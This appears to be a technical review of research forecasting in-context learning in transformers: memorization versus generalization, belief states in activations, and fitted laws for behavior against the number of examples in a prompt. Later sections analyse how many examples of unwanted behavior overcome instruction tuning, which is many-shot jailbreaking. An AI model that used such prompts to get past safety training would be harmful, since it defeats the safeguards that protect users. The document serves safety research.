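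The complexity measure also needed correcting. In three of the classification conditions, it rated the two predictors as about equally complex, although the models clearly preferred memorizing. The experimenters multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in those conditions, which restored a good match. A more serious limitation for safety is that they fitted and tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. They left new tasks to future work, but developers often most need to forecast behavior in unfamiliar contexts.

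### Deriving the switch without fitted constants

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study the same urns and replace the fitted constants with a derivation. Suppose there are D urns and K types of ball, and the training data consist of n sequences of T draws each. An ideal learner that is still estimating the urns then has an average loss above that of the finished memorizing predictor by about

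D(K − 1) / (2nT).

With 512 urns, 32 types and 128 draws per sequence, this is 62/n nats, so the learner needs about 6,200 sequences to come within 0.01 nats. The amount of data needed to learn the generalizing rule depends on the number of types but not on the number of urns. With enough urns, a model therefore learns to generalize before it memorizes. Cagnetta and Christensen's one-layer transformers followed both scales.

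Their theory also predicts how loss falls within a single context. The number of draws a predictor needs to recognize one of D known urns grows only with the logarithm of D, and after that its remaining error shrinks exponentially. Estimating an unfamiliar urn takes longer. With K types, the excess loss after t draws is still about (K − 1) / (2t), or 0.05 nats for 32 types and 310 draws. Someone who knew which predictor a model had learned could plot these shot-count curves before running it.

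Other derivations find a similar split. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, find that kernel regression also generalizes first and then memorizes, even though its features stay fixed during training and it cannot form circuits. They regard the generalizing solution as a simplified version of the memorizing one that the learner reaches first. If they are right, it may be possible to predict when a model will switch without knowing anything about its attention heads.

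### Four predictors and their attention patterns

Knowledge of a model's heads can still help establish which predictor it has learned. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

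A model can memorize or generalize here too. It can do either with 1-point statistics (how often each state occurs) or 2-point statistics (how often each state follows each other state), which gives four ideal predictors. To find the circuit behind each predictor, Gibson and colleagues ablated the connections between the model's components one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

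| Predictor | How it predicts the next state | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | From how often each state has occurred in the context | The first attention layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the context. The current state hardly matters. |
| 1-Mem | From the training chain that best fits those frequencies | The first layer attends evenly. The MLPs combine the result with the current state and retrieve stored transition probabilities. |
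| 2-Gen | From what followed the current state earlier in the context | The first layer attends to the preceding state. The second attends to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. |
| 2-Mem | From the training chain that best fits the observed transitions | The first layer attends to the preceding state. The second spreads its attention widely and averages information about pairs of states. |

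The 2-Gen circuit is an induction circuit that averages over all earlier matches. In the 2-Mem circuit, the average over pairs works as a task vector. When the experimenters took this vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from another, the model predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities. Further tests suggested that the vector encodes how probable each training chain is given the context, rather than the transition counts. In this small model, a theory of inference and a mechanistic account therefore describe the same quantity.

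Which predictor a model matches depends on the number of training chains. All models start with 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, they move to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With more, they switch abruptly to 2-Gen. If there are no more than about 7,000 chains, they eventually move from 2-Gen to 2-Mem, and beyond that number they should generalize indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated this upper threshold from how the time to memorize grows. A second method gave about 5,000.

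They explain the lower threshold as a race between circuits. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction circuit forms in about the same time regardless, and whichever circuit gets ahead suppresses the learning of the other. If this is right, slowing the induction circuit or speeding up memorizing should raise the threshold, and both did. Slowing the induction circuit roughly doubled it, and speeding up memorizing by giving the model the identity of each sequence's chain raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect capacity. In a simplified model of the 2-Mem circuit, removing one hidden layer from the final MLP cut the number of chains it could handle by a factor of ten.

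Near the lower threshold, the training data do not determine whether a model forms the induction circuit. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on 94 chains each, varying only the random seed. Some quickly formed the circuit, and others never did. Predictions of how these models would respond to a new chain, based on the training data alone, would have been wrong for many of them, but inspecting the second layer's attention would have distinguished the two groups.

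Widely spread attention in the second layer is a sign of memorizing in the models that Gibson and colleagues trained, but it doesn't prove that a model trained on more varied data memorizes. The stripped-down model has no induction circuit, yet it also learned to generalize when it had enough training chains and a large enough task vector.

### How error changes as the context grows

A theory published in 2025 gives an explicit formula for the effect of context length. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, ask what happens when the tasks in the prompt differ systematically from those in training. For a test context of ℓ examples with inputs of dimension d, their expected error has the form

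error = noise + misalignment + B × d/ℓ.

The misalignment term is small when the test tasks vary mainly in directions in which the training tasks also varied a lot, and large when they vary in directions that training hardly covered. Neither this term nor B depends on the length of the test context. Each doubling of that length therefore halves the last term, and the error falls toward a floor set by noise and misalignment. If this formula held for a model, measuring its average error at two context lengths would be enough to forecast it at every other length.

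The derivation needs strong assumptions. The model uses linear attention, which omits the step that turns attention scores into weights that sum to one. Every task is a linear regression, and the inputs, noise and task coefficients follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions. The formula is exact only in the limit where the input dimension, context length, number of training tasks and number of training sequences all grow without bound in fixed proportions.

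Letey and colleagues also tested the misalignment term on an ordinary two-layer transformer with nonlinear attention. The term's ranking of the test distributions had a correlation of 0.99 with their ranking by the model's error. A much simpler measure, which compares the two task distributions without correcting for limited data, reached 0.96, so most of the success doesn't depend on the full theory. This test kept the context length fixed, so only simulations of the linear model support the claim that error falls steadily with length.

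The two coins show how that claim can fail. Suppose a memorizing model is tested on a new coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Before seeing any flips, it predicts 0.5, an error of 0.1. As the context grows, the surplus of heads moves its prediction toward 0.8, the value for one of the memorized coins, and its error grows to 0.2. The theory rules this out by construction because linear attention cannot express the memorizing solution, as Turnbull and Simon point out.

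Error in these experiments measures how well the model picks up the task in its context, so lower error does not necessarily mean safer behavior. If the task is to imitate a hostile persona, the model gets better at imitating it as error falls.

### What is unknown for a commercial model

The forecasts in these studies depend on quantities that the experimenters chose. The experimenters know every training task and how often it occurs, which gives them the prior. They also know the task diversity and the broader distribution the tasks came from. They have a short list of candidate predictors and can calculate the probability of any context under each one.

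None of this is available for a commercial model. Outsiders rarely know what text the developer used, and the developer has no list of the tasks in it. It is also unclear what counts as one task. Labeling film reviews with the labels swapped could be a task of its own or one instance of a general task such as "follow the pattern in the examples". Both the task diversity and the complexity of the memorizing predictor depend on the answer. Later training, which turns the model into an assistant, changes the prior again.

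The number of training tasks may also be the wrong thing to measure. Turnbull and Simon kept the number fixed but made the tasks' statistics more nearly Gaussian, and found that transformers took much longer to memorize. They conclude that how closely the tasks resemble a Gaussian distribution matters more than how many there are. It isn't obvious how to apply this criterion to web text.

Even the direction of an effect may not carry over from small networks to large ones. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorize more when the training data stay the same, while Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger commercial models follow swapped labels more readily. These results are compatible because a memorizing model also uses its context to choose among stored tasks, and "reversed labels" could be one of them. But someone who knew only the result on small networks could easily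 have predicted that larger models would follow swapped labels less readily. The training procedure also matters. Gibson and colleagues derived how the time to form an induction circuit depends on sequence length, and their formula held for a simple optimizer but not for more sophisticated optimizers and ways of encoding position.

When the prior is unknown, a partial workaround is to measure the probability that the model gives a swapped label in a prompt without examples. Researchers must then estimate the weight of each added example by fitting it to the model's behavior, as in a Bayesian law for how behavior changes with the number of examples, which was first tested on synthetic data.

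Such a fit doesn't always show which predictor the model uses. Suppose a model has stored "reversed labels" as a task in which 5% of the labels are exceptions. After 16 consistently swapped examples, it would give NEG a probability of about 0.95 for the favorable third review. A model that estimates the rate of swapping by the add-one rule would give 17/18, or 0.94. After 500 examples, the first model would still give about 0.95, while the second would give 0.998. We could hardly tell the two models apart from measurements that stop at 16 examples, but we could if we knew the mechanism.

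## Belief states found in the activations of trained transformers

In the coin and urn experiments, one source produces a whole sequence. Real text is less steady, since the mood of a story or the subject of a chat can change partway through. The simplest model of a changing source is a hidden Markov process, which has a set of states that an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a token, with probabilities that depend on its current state, and may then move to another state. The best predictor of such a process tracks the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. This probability distribution is called the belief state. Since 2024, researchers have calculated belief states for small artificial processes and then found them in the activations of transformers trained only to predict the next token.

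### Updating a belief one token at a time

Suppose a process has two states. State A emits 0 with probability 0.9, state B emits 0 with probability 0.2, and both otherwise emit 1. After each token, the process switches state with probability 0.1. At the start, A and B are equally likely. If the first token is 0, the update has three steps:

1. Multiply the probability of each state by its probability of emitting 0. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for B.
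2. Divide both by their sum, 0.55, so that they add up to one. The belief in A is now 0.82.
3. Allow for a switch. A keeps 90% of its 0.82 and gains 10% of B's 0.18, which gives 0.75.

A matrix for each token combines these steps. In the matrix for 0, the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits 0 and moves to state j:

```
T(0) = | 0.81  0.09 |
       | 0.02  0.18 |
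```

If the row vector η is the current belief and x is the new token, then

new η = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x)).

Here η T(0) is (0.415, 0.135). Its entries add up to 0.55, which is the probability the predictor assigned to 0 before seeing it. Dividing by that sum gives about (0.75, 0.25). The theory therefore predicts both the belief and the next-token probabilities after every token of a context.

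| Tokens so far | Belief in A | Probability that the next token is 0 | Belief in A if the state never switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 0 0 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 0 0 0 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The last column follows the addition of log-odds described earlier, in which each 0 adds 1.50 and each 1 subtracts 2.08. With switching, older evidence counts for less. The belief in A never exceeds 0.88, however many 0s the context contains, and a single 1 after three 0s takes it below one half. Anyone who knows the matrices can calculate this upper bound without running a model, but the matrices are available only when the experimenter knows the process that generated the text.

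### A fractal in the residual stream

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) began the search for belief states in transformers. Its main example is the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and 85% of the time it emits the token that matches its state. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token moves the point according to a fixed rule, and applying the three rules repeatedly produces a fractal of triangles within triangles. The researchers could draw this fractal from the matrices that define the process before they looked inside any model, and it is hard to mistake for another pattern.

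Their transformer had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 numbers and contexts of ten tokens. For every possible input they recorded the activations a and calculated the correct belief b. They then used linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c for which

b ≈ Wa + c.

The resulting map projected the 64-dimensional activations onto the triangle, where the fractal appeared. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical point lay about 0.02 from its correct position.

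A regression with 64 inputs might produce a good match by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. When they fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error was similar. When they paired the activations with beliefs from the wrong inputs, every point collapsed to the center of the triangle. They also repeated the analysis during training and saw the fractal emerge gradually. The comparison across training matters because even an untrained network carries information about recent tokens. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) fitted such a map to an untrained transformer. It accounted for at least 83% of the variance in the beliefs, compared with more than 99% after training. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to track a hidden state.

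The 2024 experiments also tested whether activations hold more than the next-token prediction. A second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats this without marking where each group of three begins. Many contexts leave the next bit equally uncertain but differ in what they imply about later bits. An ideal predictor needs 36 distinct belief states to distinguish them. In the trained model, the distances between activations for these states closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore carried information about the whole future of the sequence.

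This matters for forecasting because two contexts can produce the same answer now and different answers later, and testing only the next answer would not reveal the difference. That difference may be hard to read from activations. In this model, no single layer held the full set of beliefs, and Shai and colleagues recovered it only by joining the activations of all layers. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without a belief that a linear map can read.

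### How attention approximates the update

Finding beliefs in the activations doesn't explain how the model computes them. The update formula works through the tokens in order, and each belief depends on the one before. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, and a head in its first layer has access only to the individual tokens and their positions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), the proposed solution is a sum:

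approximate belief = starting belief + one correction for each token.

Each correction is the change in belief that its token would cause if it were the only token in the context. Earlier tokens get smaller corrections, because the process may have switched state since they appeared. In the two-state example, a 0 raises the belief in A by 0.255 if it is the latest token, and each step further back multiplies the correction by 0.8, giving 0.204 and then 0.163. After three 0s, the approximate belief in A is 0.5 + 0.255 + 0.204 + 0.163, or 1.12. A probability can't exceed 1, and the exact value is 0.87, so a later part of the network has to fix the sum.

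Piotrowski and colleagues derived predictions for a one-layer transformer trained on versions of Mess3. Attention should fall by a constant factor with each step back, almost regardless of which tokens are present. For any given token, the vectors that the head copies should all point in the same direction. The activations should form an incorrect fractal after the attention step, and the MLP should then correct it. The trained models matched these predictions, except for the scale of the first two embedding vectors.

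Piotrowski and colleagues also predicted when a single head would fail. If the process changes state often enough, the corrections alternate between positive and negative with distance. One head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights cannot be negative. Models with one head predicted worse on such data, and adding a second head solved the problem. They therefore used the statistics of the data to predict which parts a model needs, which few mechanistic accounts can do. Their account is incomplete even for this small model, since they have no formula for what the MLP does, and the match after attention was weaker when single tokens carried more information about the hidden state.

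### Forecasting the loss at each position

Some predictions about in-context learning can be made without knowing a model's internal mechanisms. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that the training objective already guarantees in-context learning, in the sense of a loss that falls along the text. Training minimizes the sum of the losses at all positions, and the lowest possible loss at each position is the average uncertainty about the next token given the preceding ones. If the statistics of the text don't depend on position, more context can never increase this average. If a model predicts as well as possible, its loss must therefore fall or stay level as the context grows, whatever its architecture.

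For processes with known matrices, the belief updates give the exact curve of loss by token position. Flips of a coin with a known bias carry no information about later flips, so the curve is flat. If the only rule is that a 1 never follows a 1, the loss drops once, after the first token. If each sequence comes from one of two biased coins, the loss falls gradually. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on such processes, and the models' losses approached the calculated curves.

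Another of their data sets imitates the "Dursley" example. Half of the sequences contain the name "Mr. Dursley" among filler words, and half contain "Mr. Wonka". The model has to guess the name the first time it appears but can predict it every time after that, which induction heads are well suited to do. Transformers acquired this ability suddenly during training, and so did a recurrent network, which has no attention heads and reads text one token at a time. Knowing the data was enough to predict how the name's first appearance would affect later predictions, but the circuit that produced this effect could differ.

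The calculation can also show when context will mislead a model. In one experiment, the training sequences came from several coins with evenly spaced biases, and the test sequence came from a fair coin. The model's loss rose at first, because the first few flips of a fair coin look like evidence of a biased one. The size of such effects varies with the other coins in the training set, so Riechers and colleagues conclude that a model's performance on one source depends on all the others it learned from. Their proof covers only contexts drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so it probably doesn't apply to strange prompts that an attacker writes to change a model's behavior.

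### Beliefs about several things at once

Real text has many hidden variables, such as the topic, the author and the author's mood, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly as variables are added. Five variables with three values each have 243 combinations, and a belief over all the combinations needs 242 dimensions. If seeing the tokens never makes the variables dependent on each other, five separate beliefs, one for each variable, contain the same information in only ten dimensions.

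In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built this case from five hidden processes whose outputs together determined each token. The model received 432 different tokens, with no indication that each one combined five outputs. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in its activations. Each process had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. Networks wide enough to represent every combination gave similar results.

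Then the experimenters replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the five beliefs, because a token is now informative either about all the processes or about none, and a model that keeps the beliefs separate predicts less well. Early in training, models still kept them separate, compressing their activations to about ten dimensions. They added dimensions later, mainly when the noise was strong. At the early stage, a forecast from exact Bayesian updating would be wrong in a known way, because the model leaves out the links between the variables. Shai and colleagues expect that large models face extreme pressure to represent variables separately because they have so many to track. If so, large models may keep making this kind of error after training, but the experiments don't test that.

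### Reading a belief and changing it

A probe can find a belief in a model's activations even if the model never uses that belief. To test whether beliefs drive the output, Ehrlich and colleagues edited them in four-layer transformers trained on two hidden processes that respond to each other's outputs, roughly as two speakers do. The models represented a separate belief about each process. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one process with the belief from another sequence, left the other belief alone, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should now predict. In their main example, the edit closed about 98% of the gap between the model's original prediction and the calculated one. When they moved the belief only part of the way toward its replacement, the output also moved part of the way, as Bayes' rule implies.

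In any use of probes, the directions from which a probe reads a belief most accurately may have little influence on the output. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore fitted a second map, from beliefs to activations, and used it to write the new belief. The method did not work for every process. When the pair included one type of hidden process, the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap between the output and its target in three cases, but in a fourth, for unknown reasons, they left the output 41% further from the target than no edit would have.

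The experiment also changes the activations after the last layer, at the last position, where the model has only to normalize them and convert them into token scores. A successful edit shows that this final conversion depends on the belief, but it doesn't show that the model would carry the new belief forward through later tokens, which matters for forecasting a long conversation.

### Searching models trained on natural text

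Ordinary text provides no correct belief to compare with the activations. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) provides one by adding a hidden variable to text generated by Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. At each token, Jerpelea steered Gemma along one of eight unrelated directions in its activations. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens and then changed to one of its two neighbors on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million weights on about 100 million tokens of this text, without giving it any information about the directions.

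Jerpelea could calculate the correct belief at every token from the switching rule and the writer's probabilities under each direction. A linear map from the new model's activations explained 49% of the variance in that belief. The map's most probable direction was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for a random guess. This match is far weaker than the near-perfect ones on artificial processes, but the task is much harder because each token provides only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, while a 0 in the two-state example provides 1.5.

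Most of the 49% may also come from simply recognizing the typical effects of each direction. A second model learned from text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven instead of to a neighbor, and its activations still accounted for 41% of the variance on the original text. Jerpelea attributes the remaining eight points to knowledge of the ring. Separate evidence also suggests that the first model learned the ring. Its average activations for the eight directions fit a circle better in the true order than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Jerpelea didn't edit the belief, so we don't know whether it drives the output.

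The evidence is weaker for a large model trained on ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of activation directions that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, and found 13 candidates. If such a shape encodes a belief, a point's position within it should predict the next token better than any single direction does. Five candidates passed this test on points near the corners, points in the interior, or both. None of the three control groups of randomly chosen directions passed on either.

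Only one of the five groups also had support from steering. The corners of its triangle seemed to represent text in the third, first and second person. Pushing the activations toward a corner scored 0.42 for producing the intended kind of text, but a random control group scored 0.36. The original group also failed the prediction test in the triangle's interior, where the belief is a mixture and the test is most informative. Levinson calls the results preliminary and says confirming them would require text with reliable labels for the hidden state.

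Jerpelea also cites work by Sarfati and colleagues, who gave a pretrained language model numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model tracked their mean and variance and adapted when these changed. This comes closer to showing a belief update in an existing language model, but the experimenters again chose the process that generated the data, which had little to do with ordinary language.

### Could a persona be a hidden state?

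There is a good argument for treating a persona this way. A model's training text comes from many writers and characters, and predicting it well requires working out who is speaking. Riechers and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which the context gradually establishes the language, genre, author and author's attitude. In 2024, Shai and colleagues suggested that a model must infer both which user it is dealing with and that user's current state. They expected the theory to predict how quickly models adapt to different users.

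If a persona never changes within a text, evidence for it accumulates, as in the log-odds formula that Bigelow and colleagues fit to persona prompts. If personas can switch, recent examples should count for more than old ones, and a few ordinary answers could undo much of the effect of a hundred hostile ones before them. Moving the same examples to different places in a prompt would help distinguish the two cases. But a stronger effect of recent examples wouldn't prove that the model tracks a persona, since attention might give nearby text more weight for other reasons.

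The belief that matters for safety is the model's belief about which character it will write as, not its belief about the user. A model could correctly infer that a user is hostile and still answer politely, which is what developers want from an assistant. The argument by Riechers and colleagues also covers only next-token prediction, not the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Ehrlich and colleagues proved that any two interacting streams of tokens can be written as the behavior of two agents with hidden states. A conversation can therefore always be described this way, so the description alone doesn't show that a model uses anything like it.

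None of these studies calculates a belief about a persona and then finds it in a model's activations. Jerpelea's method could allow such a test. An experimenter could steer a writer model between a helpful and a hostile character at a known rate, train a new model on the text, and compare its activations with the correct belief about the character. Editing the new model's belief early in a conversation and checking its answers many turns later would show whether the belief drives its behavior.

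## Curves fitted to the number of examples in the prompt

Plotting a model's behavior against the number of examples in its prompt requires no access to its activations or training data. In 2024 Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that the effect of examples of unwanted behavior follows a power law in the number of examples. If such a formula keeps holding, a developer could test a model on short prompts and calculate how it would behave on much longer ones. But several formulas fit the results from short prompts about equally well and give different predictions for long ones.

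### Four candidate laws

*Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compares four laws. Three describe the loss on the next example, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that example. In the formulas, n is the number of examples already in the prompt, and the other letters are constants fitted to the measurements.

| Law | Loss after n examples | Constants per task |
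|---|---|---|
| Power | C n^(−α) + b | 3 |
| Bounded power | C (1 + n/s)^(−α) + b | 4 |
| Logistic | C / (1 + (n/s)^α) + b | 4 |

C sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast it falls. The constant b is a floor, the loss that remains however many examples the prompt contains. Under the power law, each doubling of n multiplies the loss above the floor by 2^(−α). If α is 0.4, each doubling cuts that loss by 24%.

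The power law gives an infinite loss at n = 0, so it cannot describe a prompt without examples. The bounded and logistic laws instead start at a finite loss of C + b, stay close to it while n is much smaller than s, and then fall toward the floor. None of the three laws explains why its constants have the values they do.

### The Bayesian law, step by step

The fourth law treats the model as choosing among a fixed list of tasks, as the memorizing predictor does with its two coins. Arora and colleagues derive it by applying Bayes' rule once per example:

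1. Before the first example, the model gives each task i a prior probability ρᵢ.
2. Under task i, an example of the kind in the prompt has probability Pᵢ. Each example therefore multiplies the weight of task i by Pᵢ, and after n examples the weight is ρᵢPᵢⁿ.
3. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the current probability of each task.
4. The probability of the next example is the average of the Pᵢ, weighted by those task probabilities.

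Together, these steps give

p(n) = Σ ρᵢ Pᵢ^(n+1) / Σ ρᵢ Pᵢ^n.

A long, clear example should count for more than a short, ambiguous one. Arora and colleagues therefore replace n, the number of examples, with Kn, where K is a fitted constant they call the efficiency. If K is 0.5, ten examples have the effect of five.

Suppose there are two tasks, and the examples demonstrate one that has a prior of 1%. Each example has probability 0.9 under that task and 0.3 under the other, so it triples the odds of the demonstrated task, as in the earlier table of log-odds. With K = 1, the probability of the next example is 0.31 at the start, 0.43 after three examples, 0.73 after five and 0.90 after ten. It cannot rise above 0.9, because that is the example's probability when the model is certain of the task.

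The Bayesian law also approaches its limit differently from the power law. In the example, once the right task dominates, each further example cuts the remaining distance to 0.9 to about a third. Under a power law with α = 0.4, n must grow about 16-fold to cut the loss above the floor to a third. The two laws can look alike over a few dozen examples and then diverge.

The proof assumes that every example in the prompt is identical, and the derivation is exact only in that case. It also gives every example equal weight as evidence, whereas in the formula Bigelow and colleagues use for personas, the evidence can grow more slowly than the number of examples.

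### Forecasts on synthetic data

Arora and colleagues first tested the laws on small transformers of up to 16 layers, trained on text from five equally common hidden Markov processes. Each example in a prompt was a sequence of 3 to 10 tokens from one of the processes, and the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the example's last token. They then fitted each law to the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest. If the examples filled the 1,024-token window, 5% is between 5 and 13 examples.

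The error is the root mean squared error divided by the average measured probability. It was 0.049 for the Bayesian law, or about 5% of the average probability, compared with 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for the logistic law and 0.114 for the bounded law. These forecasts extrapolated to roughly 20 times as many examples as the laws were fitted to.

The number of constants in each law may explain much of this result, so it isn't clearly a victory for Bayesian theory. With so few measurements, a law with many constants can match them in many ways, most of which give bad forecasts. The winning Bayesian law is a simplified version that, for examples of a given process, uses one probability for the right process and a single shared probability for all the wrong ones. This leaves 16 constants for the five processes. The full version has a separate probability for each pair of processes and 31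 constants in total. It follows the theory more closely but had the worst error of all, 0.182. The power law has 15 constants, and the logistic and bounded laws have 20 each. Another simplified Bayesian version, also with 16 constants, had an error of 0.060, hardly better than the power law.

The Bayesian advantage also disappears as more of the curve becomes available. In one round of experiments, all the models trained for the same number of passes over the same data. The table gives the average error over five model sizes.

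| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Logistic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.149 |
| 10% | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| 20% | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 50% | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

In the other round, which matched the models by computation and produced the figures quoted first, the lead had disappeared by 10%. The theory therefore helps most when data are scarcest, which is when a developer would most want a forecast.

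The constants of the Bayesian law are also meant to be interpretable, and the experiments can check whether they are. The fitted priors were somewhat noisy but roughly equal, as they should be for five equally common processes. K rose with the length of the examples and, roughly, with the depth of the model. Constants like C and α cannot be checked in a comparable way.

### Real models, fitted but not forecast

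The same four laws fit less well for seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The tests covered two reasoning benchmarks, three sets of personality questions and one set of harmful requests. For each model on each test, Arora and colleagues built 50 prompts that filled the context window with examples and recorded the probability of each successive answer.

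The average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic law to 0.168 for the power law, with three versions of the Bayesian law in between. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so these results don't establish which law describes real models.

These numbers are also errors of fit, because Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the whole curve, including the return of the suppressed behavior, and measured its error on the same points. They did not repeat the 5% test on real models, so the claim in their abstract that the laws "accurately predict" when suppressed behavior returns goes further than their experiments.

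The average also combines tests with very different errors. On the personality questions, the Bayesian law's error for the largest Llama model was between 0.008 and 0.015. The fits were worst on the harmful requests, which matter most for safety, with errors from 0.19 to 1.2 depending on the model. An error of 1.2 means that the law typically missed by more than the average probability. Part of this may come from dividing by a small number, since a model that rarely gives harmful answers has a low average.

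Two further choices limit what the fits can show. The context windows held only about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which is very short by current standards. Arora and colleagues also dropped the last 10% of each window, because many of the models performed worse there.

Arora and colleagues nevertheless draw a conclusion about mechanism. Anil and colleagues had described a simplified model of attention that would produce a power law. Arora and colleagues argue that this cannot be the real mechanism, because laws that level off at both ends fit real models better. The reasoning is valid, and this is one of the few attempts to test a proposed mechanism against a shot-count curve. But the bounded law's average error was 0.164 and the power law's was 0.168, and so small a difference is weak evidence against the mechanism.

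### What instruction tuning changes

If the constants of the Bayesian law measure what they are supposed to, they can show whether safety training lowers the prior of an unwanted behavior or weakens the evidence that each example provides. The difference matters a great deal for long prompts.

In the example with two tasks, the behavior starts at 1% and becomes more likely than not after five examples. Suppose training cuts the prior a hundredfold, to 0.01%, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Each example still multiplies the odds by three, so the transition takes nine examples, only four more than before, even though the behavior is a hundred times rarer in ordinary use. If training instead halved the evidence per example, the transition would take twice as many examples, whatever the prior. If it removed the evidence entirely, no number of examples would be enough.

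Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The fitted priors for unsafe behaviors were lower after tuning, but with enough examples the probability of the unsafe task still approached its maximum in both versions. They conclude that instruction tuning changes the prior but not how well the model can learn the behavior from examples.

The fitted constants show a less clear pattern. On the three sets of personality questions, K fell to less than half of its value in the base model, in one case from 0.109 to 0.026, while the probability of an example under the right task rose from about 0.6 to almost 1. On the harmful requests, K rose from 0.015 to 0.035 and the probability fell from 0.85 to 0.39. The weight of an example depends on both K and the ratio between the right and wrong tasks' probabilities, so these changes may partly cancel out, but constants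 other than the prior clearly moved. It is safer to conclude that tuning did not prevent the shift, and that a fit to 50 prompts cannot cleanly separate tuning's effect on the prior from its effect on the evidence.

The synthetic models give cleaner evidence because the experimenters controlled the training. When they fine-tuned a model on text from one of the five processes, the prior moved abruptly toward that process after a certain amount of data. With more fine-tuning, the model's knowledge of the other processes also changed. Both changes took more data in larger models. A small amount of direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, suppressed the other processes so thoroughly that examples could not bring them back. With more of it, even the preferred process became less probable, the curve collapsed and none of the laws fitted. Whether training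 changes only the prior depends on the method and the amount of training, so a developer cannot assume that it does for a new model.

### Two fits that agree up to 16 examples

The risk of extrapolating is easiest to see with two invented power laws:

loss A = 4 n^(−0.4)

loss B = 0.5 + 3.5 n^(−0.523).

The first curve has no floor and the second has a floor of 0.5, but both give a loss of 4 after one example and about 1.32 after 16. Converting the losses to probabilities shows how far the curves diverge.

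| Examples | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 256 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

Between 1 and 16 examples, the curves never differ by much more than one percentage point. An experimenter with 50 prompts, each of which gives a slightly different result, would struggle to tell them apart. The behavior becomes more likely than not after 80 examples under A and after about 255 under B. At 4,096 examples it occurs 87% of the time under A and 58% under B. As the number of examples keeps growing, the probability approaches 100% under A but never exceeds 61% under B.

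The disagreement comes entirely from the floor, and short prompts provide almost no information about it. A fitted value of 0.5 is where the curve would level off if the formula continued to hold, which does not establish an upper bound on the behavior. Justifying the floor would require a reason from outside the curve, such as attention that has already saturated or a stored task with a fixed rate of exceptions.

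### Longer prompts and other models

One study did test extrapolation on real language models. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, fitted a single formula to accuracy on ordinary tasks. It depends on the computation C used in training and on the length n of the prompt in tokens:

score = [1 − exp(−a C^α)] × [1 − exp(−d n^β)] × penalty.

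Each bracket rises from 0 toward 1. Because the brackets multiply, a long prompt adds little if the model had too little training to use it. The penalty factor drops sharply to zero when the prompt exceeds the model's context window. The original formula has one more constant in each bracket, but it only rescales a or d, so the individual fitted values have no separate meaning.

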